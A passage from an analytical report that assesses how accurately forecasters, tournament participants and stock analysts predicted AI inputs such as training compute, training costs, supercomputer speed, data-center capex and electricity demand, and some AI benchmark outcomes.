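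These averages depend heavily on a few questions. Without the two on graphics chips, the overall score rises to 0.93 and the compute score rises from −0.60 to 0.97, about the same as for paper counts. On four benchmark questions, the record did not change and the crowd had concentrated probability on that outcome. Without those four, the benchmark average drops from 0.79 to 0.04, hardly better than a forecast made with no knowledge. One of them was the Montezuma question for 2023. The crowd's median was wrong by a factor of 34, yet the forecast earned one of the best scores in the tournament because it also had a narrow spike of probability at the old record.

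The crowd does better on the continuous ranked probability score, which a single very bad forecast cannot dominate. Metaculus used this score to review 88 numerical AI questions. The ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly (lower is better). The site's weighted forecast, which Open Philanthropy's analyst used, did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 0.103. The weighted version makes the crowd's forecasts more extreme to correct for excess caution, but the crowd was already overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst.

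The analyst also found no drop in accuracy at longer horizons, measured from the close of forecasting to the answer, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the change in log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. The shortest horizons were about 120 days and many of the longest were about 670. Over the 550 days between them, the score could have fallen by 1.1 points, more than the crowd's average score, without the regression detecting it.

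### The Our World in Data tournament

Late in 2022, Metaculus started a second exercise, on 30 statistics published by Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends. It asked forecasters to predict the statistics' values in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, nearly 20 professionals from the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters answered 20 of the questions, and at least ten of them answered each one. Anyone could enter the public tournament, which drew an average of 19 forecasters per question. Metaculus published the results in February 2023.

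Three questions were about AI or computing: the largest training run, the fastest supercomputer and annual investment in AI companies. An exaFLOPS, a unit of supercomputer speed, is 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Quantity and year | Professional median | Public median | Outcome | Outcome ÷ professional | Outcome ÷ public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2023 (10²⁴ FLOP) | 6.5 | 13 | about 50 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
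| Largest training run, 2025 (10²⁴ FLOP) | 29 | 66 | about 500 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2023 (exaFLOPS) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2025 (exaFLOPS) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AI investment, 2023 (billions of 2021 dollars) | 195 | 282 | 168 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| AI investment, 2025 (billions of 2021 dollars) | 340 | 489 | about 490 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The training-run outcomes are estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Grok 4 probably wasn't an outlier, since Epoch AI had projected that a few models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is above both medians.

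The professionals correctly predicted that training runs would keep growing. They expected compute to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3-fold a year. Most of their error for 2025 had already appeared by the end of 2023, when the record training run used nearly eight times as much compute as their median forecast. That was an error of 0.9 orders of magnitude, out of an eventual 1.2. They had thought it likely, though not certain, that someone would soon release a model larger than Google's Minerva, the record holder at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Within about a year, Google had used almost 20 times as much compute to train Gemini Ultra. The professionals also knew that GPT-4 was coming, but OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute.

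Extrapolating a simple trend would have been more accurate. If Minerva's training compute is multiplied by four each year, the growth rate Epoch AI later used to project the largest models, it reaches 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years, about a third of the actual outcome. Cotra's 2020 forecast was even closer.

The supercomputer forecasts were too high because they extrapolated past growth. One professional explained that his median used the average growth in top speed from 2011 to 2022, which was 1.53-fold a year. Starting from 1.1 exaFLOPS in 2022, that gives 3.9 by 2025, close to both crowds' medians. He rejected the faster average since 1993 because sustaining it would have required the cost of the machines to rise by 40% a year. The record actually grew only about 1.18-fold a year, to the 1.8 exaFLOPS of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the list in November 2025. A forecast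 of no change from 2022 would have been too low by a factor of 1.6, while the two crowds' medians were too high by factors of 2.3 and 2.5.

### Investment depends on the definition

Metaculus lists AI investment in 2023 as $168.2 billion, so both groups' forecasts for that year were too high, the public's by two-thirds. For 2025, the public median was almost exactly right and the professionals' forecast was too low. Companies and investors put about $582 billion into AI that year, or roughly $490 billion after adjusting for consumer-price inflation since 2021. The public's later forecast, $634 billion in mid-November 2025, was less accurate even though more information was available by then.

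Part of the difficulty is the statistic itself, for which Our World in Data adds up mergers and acquisitions, private investments above $1.5 million, public share offerings and minority stakes. A single large takeover can change the total, and so can a change in which firms count as AI companies, a problem the professionals raised. Private investment alone was about $345 billion in 2025, in current dollars, and by that measure both medians would be too high. Neither the total nor the private figure includes what Microsoft or Amazon spends on its own data centers, which is what Wall Street analysts try to forecast.

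Money spent on a single training run is a better-defined target. In one round of Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, the median forecast from 25 people was $127.7 million, and the answer was $178 million. The error was 0.14 orders of magnitude, smaller than either group's error on training compute. By contrast, superforecasters asked about training costs in 2022 gave forecasts that were much too low.

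### Compute in two directions

For 2025, the same forecasters underestimated one kind of computing power by a factor of roughly ten and overestimated another by a factor of more than two. An average over all the compute questions would hide this. The average would also depend on how many questions of each kind the organizers happened to write. The tournament for Open Philanthropy had six questions on the TOP500 and two on training runs.

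The two quantities depend on different buyers, and governments pay for most of the top public supercomputers. The professionals noted that American projects usually run late, but they still expected the race to build AI to bring more money to these machines. The money went instead to private data centers, which their owners can leave off the TOP500 list. By spending more, AI companies could increase the size of a training run much faster than chips improved. The professionals reasoned from cost that 20% more spending a year was more plausible than 40%. That reasoning suits a government laboratory, but spending on the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year.

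This weakens the idea that inputs are easy to forecast because buyers order them in advance. El Capitan and Aurora, another American machine, were publicly known in 2022, but the forecasters still overestimated the record. The largest training runs depended on orders and budgets that companies kept private, so outsiders could not base forecasts on them.

In March 2025, the crowd still expected the speed of public supercomputers to grow rapidly. Its median forecast for June 2030 on Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) was 49.9 exaFLOPS, with half of its probability between 20 and 114. To reach that median from El Capitan's speed in November 2025, the record would have to double every year. Even reaching 20 exaFLOPS would require growth of about 1.7-fold a year, well above the rate since 2022.

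## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, whereas both Metaculus exercises relied on people who forecast on that site. The same pool of XPT participants forecast both AI inputs and AI outputs. Their teams wrote down their reasons, so we can see where some of the input forecasts went wrong.

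Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. After a fourth stage, forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 counting each target date separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes those 38.

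The organizers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's forecasts on long-range threats. Forecasts of AI spending were an exception. The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Both groups' forecasts were too low, so the debate made the experts less accurate.

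### Spending on the largest training run

The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. When the Institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, the most expensive run so far had already cost $60 million, by Epoch AI's estimate. That run produced GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 but did not release until March 2023. The superforecasters may therefore have predicted a 2024 figure that OpenAI had already exceeded.

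Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares three of the tournament's input forecasts with Cotra's and with newer data. The table gives the superforecasters' numbers. The ranges run from the group's median answer for the 5th percentile to its median answer for the 95th.

| Input | Median | Range | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $10–70 million | $60 million by 2023 |
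| Yearly growth in that cost, 2024–2050 | 1.09-fold | 1.06- to 1.11-fold | 3.5-fold since 2020 |
| Operations per dollar, 2024 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.36–1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Time for the compute needed on ImageNet to halve, 2024–2030 | 19 months | 18–41 months | 9 months up to 2022 |

The $60 million in the first row understates the error, because costs kept rising. Metaculus resolved its question on training costs at $178 million, which is five times the superforecasters' median and well above the top of their range. Their median was therefore off by 0.7 orders of magnitude, little more than two years ahead.

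The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts of the cost of the most expensive training run were worse. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million, but by early 2025 GPT-4.5 had already cost about $400 million to train. At the growth rate their medians imply, the most expensive run would reach only about $300 million in 2050. Even their 95th percentiles imply about $1 billion for 2050, the amount Cotra had expected for 2025.

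### Why they expected so little

Most low forecasts started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Several participants thought that the largest runs had cost about $10 million for years, citing Google's AlphaZero and PaLM. The median forecast of $35 million is 3.5 times that, equivalent to one year of growth at the rate Epoch AI later measured. Growth at that rate over the question's remaining two years and two months would have taken $10 million to about $150 million, fairly close to the Metaculus figure. Participants didn't have Epoch AI's measurement in 2022, but they knew that spending had been growing quickly, and many expected that growth to stop.

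They had several reasons to expect this. One team cited a note by the research group AI Impacts on a trend that OpenAI had described in 2018, when the largest training runs were doubling in size every 3.6 months. The team estimated that continuing this trend would have led to a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay. The team was right to reject the trend, but growth could have slowed without nearly stopping. Hadshar notes that an analysis with more data gives a doubling time of about six months.

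Other participants pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and suspected that the period of easy money was over. That was reasonable in 2022, and Cotra herself lowered her odds of a billion-dollar training run that summer because technology shares had slumped. Some forecasters thought developers would soon run short of text to train on, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. Others expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to offset the growth of models, so that costs would level off or even fall. One participant wondered whether researchers had been spending heavily to show off, and whether companies would soon spend more sensibly.

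Forecasters who argued for higher figures reasoned from what companies could afford. They expected rich competitors to have strong incentives to build AI products, and revenue from those products to pay for larger training runs. This is close to what happened. Yet the team that recorded the revenue argument had a median forecast for 2024 of only $25 million, lower than the superforecasters' overall figure.

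Secrecy may explain much of the remaining error. The question covered unreleased models, and Cotra had guessed that the most expensive unreleased run was two to eight times larger than the largest public one. Hadshar found no sign that the forecasters had allowed for this. Applying Cotra's multiplier to their median gives a range of $70 million to $280 million, which includes $178 million.

### Old prices and an abandoned leaderboard

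The superforecasters' estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2024 was too low by a factor of six (0.8 orders of magnitude), because many forecasters started from an outdated Wikipedia table of chip prices that the question referred them to. Five of the eight forecasters on one team did so, and the team admitted in its summary that this made its forecast faulty. They had predicted that computing would cost more in 2024 than it already did in 2022.

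The question was about retail prices at a chip's release, and large companies pay a half to a third as much. That discount helps explain why Cotra's number was higher, but it is too small to explain the whole sixfold gap. The superforecasters also expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years through 2050, which means about 18% more computation per dollar each year. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year.

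The forecasters stayed near the known trend on algorithms, which they had not done on spending. They predicted how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, and the superforecasters' medians imply a halving time of 19 months. This was the only input on which they expected faster progress than Cotra did. Their forecast was still slower than the nine-month halving time that Epoch AI published two months after the tournament closed. Over six years, a 19-month halving time gives a 14-fold gain in efficiency, and a nine-month halving time gives a 256-fold gain.

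The error in the ImageNet forecast is hard to measure because the original metric had fallen out of use. OpenAI had created a public leaderboard for efficiency, but one team found that nobody had submitted an entry. Some forecasters gave low numbers because they expected no one to work on the problem, which is different from expecting slow progress. Another team extrapolated the old trend to a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. A third wrote in its summary that "no one seems to know," and thought progress was perhaps as likely to stall as to continue.

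These errors affect any forecast that uses the tournament's estimates as inputs. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's biological anchors model and left everything else unchanged, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' prediction of slow growth in spending was the largest single cause. Hadshar also tried Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from how models improve with scale instead of from the brain. The default settings gave a median of 2036, compared with 2052 for the experts' inputs and 2065 for the superforecasters'.

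### Too few AI specialists

Few of the people who answered the input questions worked on AI. Each question had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters but only five or six AI specialists. Hadshar therefore pooled experts of every kind, which gave 14 to 21 per question, but about a third of these experts came from other fields, such as biosecurity or climate. One person's answer can greatly shift a median of five or six, so the tournament provides almost no evidence about how well AI specialists forecast inputs.

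The objection is weaker as a defence of input forecasts in general. The pooled experts forecast the cost of the largest run better than the superforecasters did, but their median of $60 million was still only a third of the figure that Metaculus used. Even their 95th percentile implied growth of less than 20% a year after 2024. Epoch AI's researchers specialised in these quantities and had data from after the tournament, yet in May 2023 they still used a range of 34% to 91% a year for future growth in spending. The trend since 2020 has been about 250% a year. More specialists would probably have raised the forecasts, though perhaps not by enough.

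### Three benchmarks and an Olympiad

Three of the output questions were about benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, and a year later several had perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

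The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, and the gap is large on a logarithmic score. If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average penalty is 2.6 and the experts' is 1.6. Answering 50% every time would have given a penalty of 0.7. The Olympiad question contributed the most to both groups' penalties.

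The superforecasters were at least as wrong about inputs as about outputs. The cost of the largest run and computation per dollar both ended up above the group's 95th percentile forecasts, meaning the superforecasters had given each outcome a chance of roughly 5% or less. They had given the three benchmark results chances of between 7% and 20%, and only the Olympiad result surprised them as much as the inputs did. This comparison covers only two inputs and four outputs, and the participants' shared doubts about AI probably affected all six forecasts. But the tournament provides no evidence that inputs are easier to forecast, at least for generalists working from public information.

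The experts' advantage on AI may also owe something to optimism about their own field. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so knowledge alone can't explain the pattern. The climate forecasts also show that the superforecasters' low numbers for AI did not come from general pessimism about technology.

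### Losing to simple rules

Across the resolved questions in all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

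Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat either "no change" or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events, such as the use of a bioweapon, that did not happen. The no-change rule gives such events a probability near zero and scores almost perfectly, while a cautious person who answers 5% or 20% scores slightly worse each time. Many other questions concerned quantities that changed slowly and kept to their trends, so adjusting the trend risked making a forecast less accurate.

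AI was an exception to the success of "no change" as a forecast. That rule would have put the cost of the largest run in 2024 at about $10 million, too low by a factor of 18, while the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of five. It would also have missed all the gains on the benchmarks. The result for all 38 questions is therefore a warning against overreacting to news on slow-moving subjects, but it does not mean that "no change" is a good forecast for AI.

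Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians did slightly better than forecasting no change, although the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps because individual errors cancel, so it does not help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people forecast 20, 50, 90, 180 and 400. Their average error is 0.38 orders of magnitude, but the median, 90, is off by only 0.05. If a shared mistaken belief makes each forecast five times lower, they become 4, 10, 18, 36 and 80. The average error rises to 0.74, and the median, 18, is also off by 0.74. The $35 million forecast was the median of more than 30 people's forecasts, and it was still inaccurate because most of them were wrong in the same direction. Many had relied on the same outdated table for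 the price of computation.

### Views on long-range risk

According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk deserved more trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

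We should expect a link this weak even if skill at forecasting AI does matter, because the groups differed little in accuracy and 38 questions are few for ranking individuals. Someone who was right about hydrogen prices and bioweapons could score well overall while misjudging AI badly. The long-range answers were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was only 3% for the same event before 2100, even though that allows 30 more years. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

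Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organizers scored those questions by how well participants predicted other people's answers. The participants who did this best also gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI, which seemed at first to support the superforecasters' view. But someone can be good at predicting other forecasters' beliefs without being good at predicting events, and most forecasters in this tournament underestimated AI.

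More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

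## Wall Street forecasts of data-center spending and electricity demand

Stock analysts who cover the big technology companies have underestimated those companies' capex three years in a row. They are better placed to predict an AI input than the superforecasters who underestimated training costs in 2022, who were generalists working from public information. The analysts follow a handful of firms, question the executives every quarter and mostly forecast only a few years ahead. Forecasts of data-center electricity use go back further, and their best-known errors were overestimates.

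### How analysts reach a consensus

Analysts at banks and brokers keep a financial model of each company, which includes its capex. They base the current year's figure mainly on guidance, the company's own statement of what it plans to spend. Alphabet, Google's parent, began 2026 with guidance of $175–185 billion and had raised it to $195–205 billion by July, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For later years, companies often give only a hint, which analysts have to turn into a number. In October 2026, for example, Amazon said that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

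Data firms combine these models into a consensus. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses one for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five large cloud companies that investors call hyperscalers. A consensus is partly a forecast and partly a record of what companies have already announced, and the forecast part shrinks as the year goes on.

### Too low three years running

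At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' consensus forecasts implied that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Growth was 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, based on yearly totals from Vanguard, an investment company. At the start of 2026, analysts expected growth of about 30% for the year, but it now looks like it will be about 90%.

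The table compares the consensus with a crude rule that repeats the previous year's growth rate. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The first two consensus figures are Vanguard's total for the previous year plus 20%, and the outcome for 2026 is still an estimate.

| Year | Consensus at start of year | Previous growth repeated | Outcome | Outcome ÷ consensus | Outcome ÷ crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
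| 2024 | 185 | 149 | 241 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 2025 | 289 | 377 | 416 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 2026 | 540 | 718 | about 799 | 1.48 | 1.11 |

The simple rule of extending the previous year's trend did worse than analysts in 2024. Capex had fallen slightly in 2023, so the rule missed the start of the boom. Once the boom was under way, assuming no slowdown would have been much more accurate than the analysts' forecasts.

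### The estimate for 2026

Goldman Sachs has published the consensus for the same five companies often enough to follow the estimate for 2026 from the beginning. The first value, $284 billion in September 2024, comes from a Goldman chart in Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026). The January 2025 value is calculated from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which put the consensus later that year at $518 billion, 65% above its level at the start of the year. Barton does not list the companies, but that total is within 2% of Goldman's. The January and February 2026 values come from Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026), the May value from the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs spots a troubling big tech trend* (2026), and the early August value from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The last row adds the $330 billion that the companies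 spent in the first half of 2026 to the $469 billion that analysts expected for the second, both from Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Consensus for 2026 (billions) | Latest figure ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $284 | 2.8 |
| January 2025 | about $314 | 2.5 |
| October 2025, before third-quarter results | $465 | 1.7 |
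| December 2025 | $527 | 1.5 |
| January 2026, before fourth-quarter results | about $540 | 1.5 |
| February 2026 | $667 | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | $755 | 1.1 |
| Early August 2026 | $794 | 1.0 |
| Late August 2026 | $799 | – |

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 2.8 (0.45 orders of magnitude), and the one from January 2026 by a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). Analysts also underestimated spending by a narrower group of companies. *A $400 billion bonanza?* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reported that in August 2025 analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend $402 billion in 2026. By October 2026, the four companies' guidance for the year totaled $720–740 billion. They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so the final figure is unlikely to change this conclusion.

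The direction of the latest revisions is less clear. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reported in November that analysts were trimming their forecasts. But in a December article on S&P Global's research, *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), 金融界 reported that analysts had raised their capex forecasts for the five companies by $189 billion for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 after the October results. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' guidance for 2026 had slipped slightly since July, so analysts may have cut their forecasts for this year while raising those for later years.

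### Why a planned quantity was still a surprise

Analysts have to forecast spending without knowing the companies' plans, which the companies announce late. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued spending guidance with a combined midpoint of $505 billion, while analysts had forecast $371 billion, according to Kindig. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Amazon alone announced $200 billion, when the consensus was about $147 billion.

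The companies then exceeded their own plans, and by October the midpoint for the same three had reached $560 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap between $371 billion and $560 billion existed before the announcements. The rest appeared when the companies changed their plans or their costs rose. A forecast based on the companies' own January budgets would still have been 10% too low by autumn.

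Analysts also kept expecting spending growth to slow. In December 2025, they forecast that it would fall from 75% in the latest quarter to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders spent 84% more than a year earlier. Some forecasters knew about this bias but didn't correct for it enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman's strategists told clients in January 2026 that spending would beat the consensus but grow more slowly. In February, they thought spending could reach $700–725 billion in an upside scenario, and by May the consensus was higher than that.

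Analysts again expected spending growth to slow sharply in 2027. The consensus in June 2026 was $920 billion, which implied that growth would fall from 84% to 22% (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Goldman's base case was $1.1 trillion. In Vanguard's series, the consensus for 2027 is also about $1.1 trillion, but the forecasts for the following three years are between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion. Analysts have therefore raised their forecasts but still expect spending to level off almost immediately. Barron's found that over the past decade analysts raised their initial capex estimates for these companies by an average of 33%. For fiscal 2027, the average increase was 183%.

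Some of the extra money pays for higher prices rather than more computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion to cover more expensive memory chips, and Meta gave similar reasons for a $10 billion increase. Accounting changes also affect the totals. Microsoft's 2026 figure fell from $190 billion to $175 billion in July because the company reclassified some data-center leases as operating expenses, but its spending plans stayed the same, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

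The five-company total is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and omits private companies and firms outside the United States. Goldman's economists tried to correct for this, mainly by subtracting what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022 and adding other AI companies. They estimated about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

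### Contracts, building sites and chips

Some evidence of future spending becomes public before the spending appears in a company's guidance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for the year, and another $152 billion, mostly in leases that had not begun. The rating agency Moody's counted $2.8 trillion of committed spending at the five hyperscalers in mid-2026 (金融界, *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元*, 2026). These contracts run for years and cover energy and inventory as well as buildings, so they can't be converted directly into next year's capex. But they make a sudden stop in spending less likely, which is hard to see in a single consensus forecast.

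Chip orders, further up the supply chain, can give early warning of changes in AI capex. Goldman's economists track imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the rental price of AI chips, and found that these indicators move before American AI capex does. In August 2026 all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. But analysts' forecasts of chip sales tend to follow capex. After the announcements of early 2026, analysts raised their estimates of Nvidia's next-year revenue by about $90 billion in a week.

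This makes some long-range projections circular. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) start from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing hardware, and add the buildings and power the chips would need. They project AI capex of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, which they rightly present as a baseline for testing assumptions. If analysts have underestimated Nvidia's sales, the baseline will also be too low.

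Construction data are a more independent source. Epoch AI (2026) uses satellite images and permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction timelines of large data centers, and in January 2026 it added a dataset on AI chip sales. A half-built site is visible whether its owner records the cost as capital spending or as a lease, and a count of chips doesn't rise when memory gets more expensive. These measures are also closer to computing power, which is the quantity that matters to someone worried about AI capabilities.

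Epoch AI's two datasets also have gaps. Epoch AI was still seeking money to extend its satellite tracking to China, and observers cannot tell from a building which models a company will train in it. It is also uncertain when new capacity will start working. Lee and Greenbaum describe a growing delay between spending and working capacity, caused by queues for grid connections, slow permits and shortages of electricians and transformers. Microsoft cut its guidance by another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Both datasets are also too new to show whether forecasts built on them would have beaten the consensus over several years.

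### Electricity: too high, then too flat

Under Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions of $80,500 and 3,000 watts per chip, plus 20% for cooling and other overheads, each billion dollars spent on chips adds about 45 megawatts of electricity demand. For a long time, electricity forecasts were too high, even though spending forecasts were too low.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's output within a decade. In 2001 Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory added up the consumption of each type of office and network equipment and put the total at about 2%. A decade later Jonathan Koomey, a Stanford researcher who had worked on the earlier estimates, found that data centers used roughly 2% of the country's electricity in 2010.

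Official forecasters also overestimated data centers' electricity use, though by less. The US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress in 2007 that US data centers had used 61 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006 and could use more than 100 by 2011. The Berkeley laboratory's 2016 report estimated that they used about 70 in 2014, up just 4% from 2010.

Masanet and colleagues (*Science*, 2020) estimated that the computing work done by the world's data centers rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per unit of work fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level because servers became more efficient, operators ran several jobs on machines that had once sat mostly idle, and companies moved their work from small server rooms into large data centers with better cooling.

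The flat trend in data-center electricity use then ended. The laboratory's 2016 report had projected that US data centers would use 73 terawatt-hours in 2020. Its next report, in December 2024, estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and attributed much of the growth to servers with AI chips. A forecast that extended the flat trend to 2023 would have been too low by a factor of 2.4. For 2028, the laboratory projected a range of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, which is wide partly because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install.

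The International Energy Agency (IEA) has so far been much more accurate with a short-range forecast of electricity demand than analysts were with capex forecasts over a similar period. In January 2024 the IEA expected data centers and cryptocurrency mining together to use slightly more than 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050. About 160 TWh of that was for cryptocurrency, leaving roughly 640 TWh for data centers. The agency later put data centers' use at about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. If use grows by another 17% in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, and the central forecast will have been about 10% too high.

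Over two years, data-center electricity demand is easier to forecast than capital spending because it depends on every server already running, including the many that have nothing to do with AI. Capital spending covers only what companies add in a single year, so it can double without doubling the number of machines in use. Over a decade, electricity demand is no longer easier to forecast, because small yearly efficiency gains compound and can offset even very large growth in computing.

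### How predictable is investment?

A company's capex for the current year is fairly predictable once it has issued guidance. Recent forecasts made a year ahead were too low by a factor of about 1.5, and those made two years ahead were too low by a factor of nearly three. These errors are much smaller than the 17-fold miss on training compute by Metaculus' professional forecasters. They are still too large for a government that wants to know how much computing power AI developers will have in two years, which is a reason to give investment forecasts a wide range.

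Adding half to analysts' forecasts would have worked well for 2025 and 2026, but a correction learned during a boom will fail when the boom ends. Forecasters who overestimated electricity demand around 2000 had also seen fast growth and assumed it would continue. The flat decade that followed then led forecasters to underestimate demand.

Further growth in capex will depend more on lenders. According to S&P Global's figures, the five companies' planned capex for fiscal 2026 to 2028 will use all the cash their operations generate. After the October results, analysts raised their capex forecasts by $189 billion but their forecasts of that cash by only $102 billion. Lenders will look at whether AI companies' revenue keeps rising, so a forecast of investment in 2028 is partly a forecast of AI outputs.

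## Forecasts that AI would run out of training text

A company can buy more chips, but the supply of human writing grows by only a few percent a year. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, a team centred on Epoch AI, forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text, probably before 2026. The forecast got more right than it might seem, given that models are still improving after that date.

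The team made two estimates of how much text existed. The larger covered nearly everything people write online, which the team called low-quality text. It combined five methods, such as counting internet users and measuring Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The central estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion.

The smaller estimate covered filtered text, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had recommended. The team counted the available books, papers and public code, assumed these make up 30–50% of a good dataset, and arrived at 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17 trillion). They expected this stock to grow by 4–5% a year, in line with the world economy.

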